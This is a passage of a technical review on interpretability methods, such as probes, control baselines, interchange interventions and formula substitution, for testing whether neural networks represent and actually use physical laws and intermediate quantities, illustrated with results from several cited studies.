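| one unit equals E | the unit's value, from x alone | yes | no |
| two units equal x and v | the true energy, from the two units | no | yes |
| one unit equals x | the true energy, from that unit | no | no |

The probe fails in the third row because a weighted sum of x and v changes sign when both x and v do, while the energy stays the same. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, saw a similar failure when they made a pendulum network pass all its information through two units. A linear probe for the energy had an R² of about 0.003, and they concluded that the units held the pendulum's state instead of its energy.

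Some papers use "recoverability" to mean presence. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) defines it as the share of the variation in a layer's input that a decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output.

### Present but not recovered

The search in the second row of the table fails because it lacks a variable. A search can also fail because the network stores the quantity in an awkward form, such as E³ instead of E. If E is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a linear probe for E still has an R² of 0.84. But ignoring constants, a search that matches values needs 23 nodes to write the cube of x·x + v·v. If it matches gradients instead, it needs only the 7 nodes for the sum itself.

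The search may also be too weak. PySR recovered only 29% of ERBench's formulas with default settings, so one failure is weak evidence about a network. A good control gives the same search exact values of the target, with the same inputs and number of points. If it still fails, the fault lies with the search or its inputs. Vafa and colleagues ran this kind of control and showed that PySR could find Newton's law from their oracle's forces.

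A weak readout can miss a quantity that is present. Spiridonov and colleagues found that larger decoders kept reconstructing more of the input from layers that compress it, so they treat each score as a lower bound on how much of the input the layer retains.

### Recovered but not present

In the third row, the search does the squaring, and the network only passes on its inputs. The law can also come from training a probe rather than from the network. Suppose a network's activations contain the distance r but not 1/r², and we train a flexible probe to predict true gravitational forces from them. The probe learns to calculate 1/r², and PySR then finds 1/r² in the probe's outputs. A linear probe is less risky because it can only take weighted sums of the activations, but with hundreds of activations it can still approximate many functions.

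One control is to run the same probe and search on the raw inputs. Another is to train the probe on labels computed from a false law, such as 1/r³. If the search returns whichever law we used for the labels, we can't infer from its result which law the network learned.

### What a high probe score needs beside it

An untrained network is an important baseline because even random units transform their inputs in useful ways. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1. A linear probe on x alone cannot predict x², but the outputs of two untrained units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x) add up to |x|, which predicts x² with an R² of 0.94.

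Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used both baselines. They trained transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B, where D is the digit's position, counting from zero on the right. The formula is

digit = ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For the tens digit of 137, N = 137, B = 10 and D = 1. Dividing gives 13.7, rounding down gives 13, and the remainder is 3.

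| Quantity | R² from N, B and D directly | Best R² from the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| B^D | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| N/B^D | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| final digit | 0.33 | 0.94 |

The raw inputs don't explain the high probe scores. But probes on untrained copies of the networks also predicted the intermediate quantities, in some cases almost as well as probes on the trained networks. For N/B^D, training closed at most a third of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one.

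A network trained on the wrong physics is an even stricter baseline. Modgil (2026), in *Readable Is Not Steerable*, trained networks on simulated two-dimensional fluid flow and probed them for several quantities, including enstrophy, a measure of how strongly the fluid swirls. The main network learned to predict its own later activations. One comparison network learned the same task with invented dynamics, and another received only single frames.

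| Training | R² for enstrophy | R² for number of vortices |
|---|---|---|
| real fluid motion | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| invented motion | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| single frames | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| none | 0.73 | 0.53 |

Training helped, but training on real fluid dynamics helped no more than training on invented motion or single frames. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the invented motion was slower and so easier to predict, and the single-frame network saw shifted and rotated copies of its images. Still, the usual comparison with an untrained network would have suggested that the main network had learned about fluids by predicting them.

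**Shuffling the labels** shows how well a probe can do by chance. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the target values ten times, retrained the probe each time, and reported how much lower the error was with the real values. It used this score for regression because raw error is hard to interpret.

Shuffling labels across all states can fail to reveal that a probe relies on a shortcut. In a system that loses energy, for example, a probe could predict the energy fairly well from how much time has passed. If the energies are shuffled only among states recorded at the same time, a probe trained on them can still use this shortcut, so the real probe has to do better than the shortcut alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applied the same idea to states at different positions in a language model's reasoning, and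 all 50 of its main probes beat the shuffled versions.

**Control tasks** test whether a probe is memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed a language model for parts of speech, such as noun or verb. They then gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probes again on these labels.

| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels |
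|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% |

The two probes do equally well on the real task, but the neural network probe can learn almost any labelling of the words, so its success is weaker evidence about the language model. A similar test for a physical system could give each trajectory a random number instead of its energy.

A high control score can be ambiguous, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a score of 74% on random labels for a probing method, although other tests suggested that the method could learn little by itself. The paper argues that the probe may not be solely responsible for such a score, because the model's activations may carry the information needed to learn the random labels.

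### Swapping the energy

The network might not use a quantity to make its predictions, even if the quantity passes all these controls and a search recovers the right law. Liao and Cao call such use "deployment" and tested for it with an interchange intervention.

They first fit a linear probe for a conserved quantity φ, such as energy. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction **û** among the activations. They then take a target state s and a donor state s′ with activations **h**(s) and **h**(s′), and replace the target's component along **û** with the donor's:

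**h**_new = **h**(s) + **û**·(**û**·**h**(s′) − **û**·**h**(s)).

For example, if **û** is (1, 0), the target's activations are (1, 3) and the donor's are (4, 7), the new activations are (4, 3). The rest of the network then runs as usual. Liao and Cao choose one number g from the output and record how much it changes, Δg. They compare this with the difference in the conserved quantity, Δφ = φ(s′) − φ(s), over many pairs:

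τ = correlation between Δg and Δφ.

A τ near 1 means the output rises and falls with the donor's energy, and a τ near 0 means it does not. The controls repeat the swap along a random direction and along the direction of a probe trained on shuffled labels.

Liao and Cao's main example is a small network trained to predict a pendulum's next state. A probe recovered the energy from the network's activations with an R² of 1.00, but τ was −0.01. They then kept the network fixed and trained a new output head on the same activations to predict how high the pendulum would swing, which depends only on its energy. With this head, τ was 0.97. The table gives some of their other results.

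| System | Quantity | Probe R² | τ, next state | τ, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Particle pulled to a centre | angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Planetary orbit | energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Poseidon-B | kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

Poseidon-B is a network with 158 million parameters that other researchers had trained to predict fluid flows. Liao and Cao tested it on 512 simulated flows without changing its weights. They conclude that such networks represent conserved quantities without using them, and that the training objective determines whether a network uses them.

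### What the two values of τ measure

The high values are weak evidence, because the new head almost guarantees them. Suppose the head is linear and identical to the probe, so that it computes **w**·**h** + b. After the swap, its output changes by exactly

Δg = **w**·**h**(s′) − **w**·**h**(s),

which is the difference between the probe's own predictions for the two states. If the probe is accurate, τ has to be close to 1. Liao and Cao's heads were small neural networks, so the match is not exact, but they trained the heads to output the quantity, or something equivalent, from the same activations. The original network did not change at all, so it cannot have started using the energy.

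A more conservative estimate also gave a much lower value for the pendulum, 0.17 instead of 0.97, though it was still clearly above zero.

Low values of τ have a different problem, which is that opposite changes can cancel. Suppose a network uses the energy E to predict the velocity of a mass on a spring. At x = 0, raising E from 0.5 to 2 doubles the speed from 1 to 2, so the predicted velocity changes by +1 if the mass is moving right and by −1 if it is moving left. With equal numbers of each, τ is zero, even though the swap changed every prediction.

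Liao and Cao describe g only as the "invariant-sensitive" coordinate of the output, so it is unclear how far this affects their results, but their own explanation suggests that it does. They say the next-state test measures "how much the invariant already leaks into the output coordinates", not whether the invariant is useful. Momentum, which is a sum of velocities, gave a strong τ, while energy, which depends on squared velocities, did not. They also report −1.02 for momentum in one system, which is impossible for a correlation. Comparing each edited prediction with the state that the donor's energy implies would avoid the cancellation.

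### When an edit has no effect

Even with a better measure of the output, a failed edit would not prove that a network doesn't use the energy. If two units both encode the energy, an edit might change one while the next layer uses the other. Liao and Cao acknowledge this and treat their positive values of τ as lower bounds. In pendulum networks with heads for the energy, widening the hidden layer from 16 to 64 units lowered τ from 0.70 to 0.19, while the probe's R² stayed at 0.98. They attribute the drop to redundant copies of the energy, which could also hide its use in the next-state test. Replacing up to 16 directions at once did not change the next-state result for the pendulum, which is some evidence against hidden use there, but they judged that result by slopes, which can cancel in the same way as τ.

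The probe's direction may also be the wrong one to edit. Suppose one unit holds E + n and another holds n, where E is the energy and n is an unrelated quantity. The best probe subtracts the second unit from the first, so editing along its direction raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount. If the next layer adds the two units, its output is E + 2n, which depends on the energy but does not change with the edit. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes this problem in brain recordings, where decoders cancel noise by giving weight to sources that carry no relevant signal.

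An edit can also create a contradiction. If x = 1 and v = 1, the energy is 1, so setting the stored energy to 4 without changing x and v describes an impossible state for that spring. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. If a network's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They found that three common kinds of intervention produce unnatural activations. Some are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers, but others can set off pathways that ordinary inputs never activate. An edit can therefore change the output even though the network doesn't normally use the quantity in that way.

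Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, found a case where edits along a probe's directions failed but another edit worked. Their network predicted the next view of two moving discs, and a linear probe recovered the discs' positions and velocities from its activations with an R² of 0.87. The researchers edited the activations to move a disc, then scored the prediction on a scale from −1 (matching the original scene) to +1 (matching the edited scene). Editing along the probe's directions scored −0.10, even though the probe's output then matched the new position exactly. They then trained a second network to produce activations from the discs' true state. Overwriting all the activations at one layer with this network's output scored +0.59.

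So some activations do make the network draw the disc in its new place, but editing along the probe's directions doesn't produce them. The successful edit doesn't prove that the network stores positions. Brodjian and colleagues think the edit works by writing a rough version of the next view, which later layers refine.

### A cleaner case of presence without use

Several of these problems don't arise in Darade and Thorat's digit-finding transformers. A probe could read N/B^D from the activations at the D token, so the network might have calculated the quotient there and sent it to the positions that write the answer. To test this, they ran the network on a second input and replaced everything the answer positions read from the D token with the values from that run. If the answer positions got the quotient this way, changing N, B or D in the second input should change the answer.

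| What differed in the second input | Kept the original answer | Gave the second input's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.8% |

The route carries information about which digit to find, but nothing about N or B that affects the answer. This test doesn't depend on the direction of a probe, and it checks for a specific new answer, so changes cannot cancel out. Its conclusion covers only this one route, and Darade and Thorat acknowledge that the answer positions might still calculate N/B^D themselves from information that reaches them by other routes.

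### Twelve models in two groups

Liao and Cao also argue that their measure predicts which networks will work under new conditions. They took twelve models trained on a task with a misleading shortcut. A probe recovered the relevant quantity from every model with an R² of 1.00. For each model, they calculated a gap, the τ for the new head minus the τ for the model's own output. This gap had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy on out-of-distribution tests.

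The twelve models form two groups of six, one with gaps of about −0.13 and an accuracy of 0.14, the other with gaps of about 0.66 and an accuracy of 1.00. Any measure that separated the groups would give a correlation close to 1. Showing that the gap predicts performance would require models with many different degrees of reliance on the shortcut.

In the pendulum test, a large gap is a sign that the network represents the energy without using it, whereas among the twelve models, those with a large gap are supposed to be the ones that use the quantity. The experiment does support the narrower point that a perfect probe score cannot distinguish a model that will generalise from one that will fail.

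### The most readable layers

In video models, too, a probe's score can be a poor guide to what matters. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) studied three models that generate video by gradually removing noise. They ran the process backwards on existing clips to obtain the models' activations, then trained linear probes to tell physically plausible clips from impossible ones. Probing the compressed video that the models take as input gave 50% accuracy, which is chance, while probing the best layer of one model, WAN-1.3B, gave 89%.

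They then generated new videos while adding noise to the output of one layer at a time. The layers where noise reduced the videos' plausibility most were often not the ones where the probes performed best.

| Model | Most readable layer | Layers most sensitive to noise |
|---|---|---|
| WAN-1.3B | 22 | 0–8, especially 3–5 |
| CogVideoX-2B | 21 | the first few |
| LTX-2B | 17 | early and late |

This is good evidence against assuming that the most readable layer is the one the models use, but weaker evidence about where they use physics. The noise damages everything in a layer, and earlier damage can spread through more layers. Esmati and colleagues also measured plausibility with their own probes, so a change in the score might reflect some other change in the video. Editing only the plausibility signal and having people judge the results would be a more direct test.

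### How the objective shapes what is present

The best evidence for Liao and Cao's view that objectives matter comes from networks they trained separately on the same system, a 32-number simulation of a wave. In these, the objective changed the network itself, not just a head added afterwards. A probe recovered the energy with an R² of only 0.13 from a network trained to predict the next state, compared with 0.99 from one trained to output a quantity related to the energy.

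This result concerns presence and weakens another of their findings. Their main table lists the wave system with a probe R² of 0.99 and a next-state τ of 0.00, as an example of energy that is readable but unused. If the R² in the next-state network was 0.13, the energy was hardly readable there.

In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) found a similar effect in a game with known rules. Tsiokos trained small recurrent networks on boards where each of four records placed a mass in one of five slots. The networks had to predict the probabilities for the next board's category, which depend on the total mass in slot 1 and on earlier boards. After training, a linear probe read the slot 1 total correctly on 97–98% of boards. For the other slots, which the task didn't require, accuracy fell from 24–37% before training to 5–10% afterwards. In a second version of the game that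 required all five totals, probes read every total correctly on at least 88% of boards.

Tsiokos distinguishes presence, which the paper calls recoverability, from several other properties, including computation and access. Computation means that the network can output the right totals, and access means that the totals reach the part of the network that makes the prediction. Networks trained to output both the totals and the prediction got all five totals right on about 80% of boards, but their predictions put hundreds of boards in the wrong category. Tsiokos then fed the totals into the prediction and trained the networks again.

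| Connection | Boards misread, out of 24,435 (three networks) |
|---|---|
| totals not connected | 331, 725, 637 |
| fixed totals connected | 259, 69, 58 |
| totals connected and still learning | 117, 43, 39 |

The networks could therefore produce useful totals without making full use of them. The format of the totals also affected accuracy. Networks given the exact totals misread at most 2 boards when each possible total had its own input, but 10 to 317 when each total was given as a number between 0 and 1.

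This experiment shows that the totals help once they are connected, but it doesn't show whether the original networks used totals of their own. Tsiokos tested this in networks trained on the second version of the game by swapping the activations for one slot's total between boards. But between 188 and 436 of every 1,024 swaps also changed another slot's total, so the test could not show that the networks used the totals. Tsiokos points out that this isn't evidence that the networks did not use them.

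## Testing whether a network follows the steps of a formula

A network can use a quantity without following the formula that contains it. One that looks forces up in a learned table uses the distance r, but it doesn't calculate 1/r². That formula has one step in between, s = r², so a claim that a network follows it makes three predictions:

1. Both r and s are present in the activations.
2. Changing r from 1 to 2 changes s from 1 to 4 and the force from 1 to ¼. Changing only s to 4 also gives a force of ¼, but leaves r at 1.
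3. Both results hold at every distance for which someone claims the law, and not only at the distances that were convenient to test.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar standard called compositional faithfulness. An explanation is compositionally faithful if someone could use it to rebuild what each component computes, to within a set error. This is stricter than matching only the final output, because errors in two components could cancel. The explanation may still leave out detail. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the example of assembly code, which describes a computer's steps precisely without mentioning individual bits of memory. Similarly, an explanation can describe a network as squaring r without listing the ten small operations the network uses to do it.

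### Transformers trained on an oscillator

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) made the fullest attempt to identify the steps a network follows in a physics calculation, in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* They trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers, on simulated masses on springs. Each network received a series of positions x and velocities v at equal time intervals Δt, and predicted the next pair. The frequency ω and the interval varied between series, so the network had to infer from the earlier readings how one state leads to the next.

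The equations of motion are d(x, v)/dt = A·(x, v), where A is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−ω², 0). Kantamneni and colleagues considered three standard methods for stepping forward in time. Each method needs a different matrix, which they call its intermediate.

- **Linear multistep** adds up earlier states and their rates of change. It needs AΔt.
- **Taylor expansion** adds up powers of AΔt, each with a smaller weight than the last. They looked for the third power, (AΔt)³.
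- **The matrix exponential** is the sum of the whole infinite Taylor series, written e^(AΔt). Multiplying the current state by it gives the next state exactly.

The table shows what each method predicts for ω = 1, starting from x = 1 and v = 0. It uses the simplest multistep method and a Taylor expansion up to the third power.

| Method | Next (x, v), Δt = 0.5 | Next (x, v), Δt = π |
|---|---|---|
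| Linear multistep | (1, −0.5) | (1, −3.14) |
| Taylor expansion | (0.875, −0.479) | (−3.93, 2.03) |
| Matrix exponential | (0.878, −0.479) | (−1, 0) |

To work out what would count as evidence, Kantamneni and colleagues first studied an easier task, y = wx, where the network sees several pairs (x, y) and must predict y for a new x. The obvious intermediate is w, but a network can do without it. Given x₁, y₁ and x₂, it could compute (y₁/x₁)·x₂, which calculates w on the way, or (x₂/x₁)·y₁, which doesn't. They settled on four criteria for the use of a method:

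1. A probe can read the intermediate from the activations.
2. Networks that encode the intermediate better also predict better.
3. The intermediate explains most of the variation in some of the activations. They tested this with a reverse probe, which predicts the activations from the intermediate.
4. Changing the intermediate changes the output as the method predicts.

The fourth is the strongest and the hardest to meet. An edit meant to set w to 0.5 in the easy task worked fully in only 4 of 25 networks and partly in another 5. Some networks encoded w² instead of w, and after the edit their outputs sometimes matched w = 0.5 and sometimes w = −0.5, since both have the same square.

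The matrix exponential came first on every criterion for the oscillator.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe R² | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Best reverse-probe R² | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Networks that beat guessing after the edit | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

For the last row, they replaced activations with the reverse probe's prediction from the intermediate, which erased anything else the activations stored. "Guessing" means always predicting the average of the data. The edited networks' errors were about a tenth as large with the matrix exponential as with the other two intermediates. They also computed the intermediate for a false Δt and checked whether the network predicted the state after that interval. This too worked best with the matrix exponential.

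They concluded that the networks probably use the matrix exponential and perhaps nothing else. When they generated artificial activations from e^(AΔt) alone, probes for the other two methods' intermediates scored about as well as in the real networks, so those methods' scores may be a side effect of the networks using the matrix exponential.

This is good evidence that the networks store something close to e^(AΔt) and that their predictions depend on it. It is weaker evidence that they follow the formula's steps. Beating the average is an easy test, and 7 of the 25 networks failed it. The two alternative methods were also unlikely to do better, because the training intervals ran up to a full cycle and both methods are accurate only for short intervals, as Kantamneni and colleagues point out.

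The methods tested did not include a stronger alternative, the recurrence from the earlier comparison of three oscillator methods, which is also exact. The recurrence needs only cos(ωΔt), which is one of the numbers in e^(AΔt), so a network that used it would appear to be partly using the matrix exponential. Changing the latest velocity in the input could distinguish the two methods. With ω = 1 and Δt = 0.5, adding 0.1 to that velocity should raise the predicted next position by 0.048 if the network multiplies by the matrix exponential. If the network uses the recurrence, which predicts positions from positions, the change should have no effect, provided that the network's estimate of the frequency stays the same.

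The result also did not hold for oscillators that lose energy. The best reverse-probe R² fell from 0.78 to 0.16, and all three intermediates together explained less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the networks may have used a method not on their list. Their experiments covered only small networks with one attention head per layer, trained on data without noise.

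Later work examined which methods a given network design can carry out. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified transformer with a single attention head to predict an oscillator's next position from the last two. The exact rule has the form x(t+1) = a₁·x(t) + a₂·x(t−1). Attention weights are always positive, and this network multiplies both by the same output weight, so its versions of a₁ and a₂ must have the same sign. With a stiff spring, both true coefficients were negative (−0.44 and −0.98), and the network learned the motion. With a softer spring, a₁ was positive and a₂ negative, and the network missed the natural frequency until it was given a second head.

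For a lightly damped oscillator, a₁ is positive whenever there are more than four readings per cycle, so this design fails on any finely sampled oscillation. We can therefore rule out the recurrence in that case without probing. This argument doesn't apply to Kantamneni and colleagues' networks, because most had several layers and all received velocities too.

### A radar network and the Doppler law

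An object moving towards or away from a radar at speed v shifts the frequency of the echo by f = 2v/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 5.2 cm, for example, someone approaching at 1 m/s shifts the echo by about 38 Hz. *LAWFUL* (Chen, Parker and Arora, 2026) tests whether a transformer called MoCap-to-Radar uses this law. The network takes the positions of 53 markers on a walking person and predicts the radar's spectrum, which shows how much of the echo arrives at each frequency. Neither v nor f appears as a number in the training data, although f is easy to calculate from a spectrum.

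Chen and colleagues list four gaps in existing methods for testing whether a network follows a physical law:

1. No measure of causal consistency covers a continuous range of altered states.
2. No test shows whether the responsible part of the network works over the law's whole range.
3. No procedure checks what the law forbids or requires to stay constant.
4. No measure tracks how a derived quantity, such as velocity, passes through the network.

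They say that LAWFUL closes the first two and lays groundwork for the others.

Their basic test multiplies the person's speed towards or away from the radar by a factor α and leaves sideways motion alone. By the Doppler law, the average frequency should also change by a factor of α. If m(α) is the factor by which the network's frequency changes, the score is

1 − Σ(m(α) − α)² / Σ(α − average α)².

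A perfect network scores 1. A network that ignored the change would have m(α) = 1 throughout and score about −2.2 over the tested range of α, from −1.16 to 1.16. Negative values of α reverse the motion. The range stops at 1.16 because the radar can only measure speeds up to 2.6 m/s, which is 1.16 times the fastest average body speed in the training data.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the components responsible among the network's 18 (16 attention heads and two MLPs). They ran the network on the original motion but replaced the activations of some components with those from the altered motion.

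| What received the altered motion | Score |
|---|---|
| Whole network | 0.99 |
| A circuit of nine components | 0.90 |
| The other nine | −2.5 |
| The circuit, with activations from a random other moment | −2.1 |

Half of the network therefore carries nearly all of the response. Seven of those nine components compare different moments in time, as we would expect for a calculation of speed. Probes gave similar evidence. No single head in the circuit predicted a marker's velocity with an R² above 0.21, but the heads together reached 0.76. The MLP that follows the time-comparing heads reached 0.56, but this fell to almost zero when Chen and colleagues replaced those heads' output with its average.

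They also separated which moments a head reads from the information it reads there. Altering only which moments it reads preserved much more of the Doppler response. They suggest that the network picks pairs of moments to compare, with longer gaps for slower motion. Of the two most important heads, one mostly reads the beginning of each recording window and the other the end.

LAWFUL tests the third prediction, about range, better than most studies do. The whole network stayed close to the law within the radar's limits and drifted from it beyond them. The circuit alone began to drift earlier when the motion was reversed. The test changed every marker's speed by the same factor, though, so it doesn't show how the network handles a person who swings one arm faster. The slope m(α) can also hide mistakes, because fast motion dominates it. In *What Physics do Data-Driven MoCap-to-Radar Models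 Learn?* (2026), an earlier study by the same authors, a network of the same design gave reversed motion the correct sign only about 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%.

That study also shows why the score should be used alongside other tests. A simple network scored 0.65 on a similar test even though its predicted frequencies had a correlation of only 0.01 with the expected ones. Among the better networks, removing attention across time raised the prediction error by less than 3% but lowered the score from 0.92 to −1.12.

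The second prediction remains untested because nobody changed the network's internal value of v from 1 to 2 m/s and checked whether the frequency doubled. The swaps moved whole components' activations, which contain much more than velocity. The experiments show that the output follows the Doppler law and which components are responsible, but the network might reach the frequency without first calculating a velocity. Closing the fourth gap would help settle this.

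### Replacing activations with a formula

Another test puts the formula inside the network and checks whether the rest still works. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, did this with a formula for how networks store lists and sentences. It assumes that each item has a vector f, its filler, and each position has a vector r, its role:

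activations = W·(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b.

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. W stretches and rotates the result, and b shifts it. For example, suppose A is 1, C is 3, and the first and second positions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then CA becomes 3·(1, 0) + 1·(0, 1) = (3, 1), while AC becomes (1, 3). Adding only the letters' values would give 4 for both and lose their order.

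McCoy and colleagues first trained ten networks to reverse lists of up to six letters. One half of each network compressed the list into a vector, and the other half produced the reversed list from that vector. The researchers fitted the formula to these vectors, then used it in place of the first half. When the formula's roles counted positions from both ends of the list, the second half still gave the right answer at least 99.98% of the time in every network. Counting from the left alone worked poorly. So did giving each letter a role based on its neighbours, although that version had 729 roles to adjust, compared with 21 for counting from both ends. The formula's success therefore doesn't come only from having many adjustable numbers.

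They then tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. They replaced the activations for the problem's words and numbers in all 25 layers, but kept the model's own activations for the fixed instructions. Accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on every task.

The formula also predicts how to edit part of the activations. Subtracting the term for 3 in its position and adding the term for 8 should change the 3 into an 8. In −2 + 3 × −4, this should change the answer from −14 to −34, and edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, including moving an adjective from one noun to another, the average was 90.3%. These edits are much stronger evidence than the replacement alone, because the formula predicts a specific new answer for each one.

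### Why a successful substitute can take different steps

A successful replacement shows that the formula supplies everything the later layers need for the task, but not how the network produced the original activations. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks multiply fillers by roles, and they leave the study of the actual process to future work.

In the arithmetic task, the formula adds one term for each number or symbol. Such a sum cannot equal the product of two numbers for every pair, so a linear probe could not read −12, the product of 3 and −4, from the replaced activations. If GPT-OSS normally multiplies while it reads the problem, the replacement deletes that step and the model has to multiply later, when it prepares its answer. If it always multiplies later, the replacement does not change its steps, and the model's accuracy would be high in either case.

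A substitute can also contain more than the original. As McCoy and colleagues note, a formula that counts positions from both ends could perfectly match a network that counts only from the left. In another experiment, they trained a separate network to reconstruct a sentence from GPT-OSS's activations at the full stop. It got 71% of complex sentences exactly right from the real activations and 96% from the formula's version. They take this as a sign that the model follows the formula imperfectly and that the substitute removes the noise. As with the dark matter formula, the substitute's better performance is evidence that it differs from the original.

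The same problem affects replacements for whole layers, such as SymTorch's formulas for a language model's MLPs. Researchers also use transcoders, networks trained to imitate MLPs with components that are easier to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that researchers judge transcoders only by whether their outputs match the original's. The outputs often don't match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when transcoders fully replaced one model's activations, its top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the outputs match exactly on a given prompt by keeping the original attention patterns and adding a correction for each layer's error.

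*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one proposed remedy, which is to train the transcoder to match the original's derivatives as well as its outputs. This should make the transcoder more accurate on inputs near the training data, but matching derivatives, like AI Feynman's gradient tests, can't show that the steps match.

A test that replaces smaller pieces of a network is less likely to miss a difference between the network's steps and the formula's, because each replacement has to produce values that the next piece can use. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) applies this kind of test, component by component, to an explanation of a network that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Replacing one component with a decision tree changed about 1.3% of the answers, but the figure rose to 25% when the researchers left out a step that amplified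 the tree's output before passing it on. A substitute can therefore fail because its values have the wrong scale, even if its logic is right.

### What each test can refute

Suppose three networks each output the force 1/r² and contain r² in their activations. Network A computes r² and divides 1 by it. Network B looks up the force from r and never uses its r². Network C calculates the force both ways and averages the results. We test each at r = 1, where the correct force is 1.

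| Test | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation: delete r² | wrong force | 1 | wrong force |
| Interchange: swap in r² = 4 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Substitution: replace the force with 1/r² | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablation refutes the claim that B needs its r², but it cannot distinguish A from C because it shows only that something broke. The interchange has a specific predicted result, 0.25, so it also refutes the claim that C computes its force only by dividing by r². Both refutations are uncertain if the network might hold a second copy of r² that the experimenter missed.

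Although substitution can't refute any of these claims about steps, it can refute the claim that the later layers need only 1/r². If those layers also get the direction of the force from the same activations, replacing the activations with 1/r² alone would make the predicted orbit wrong.
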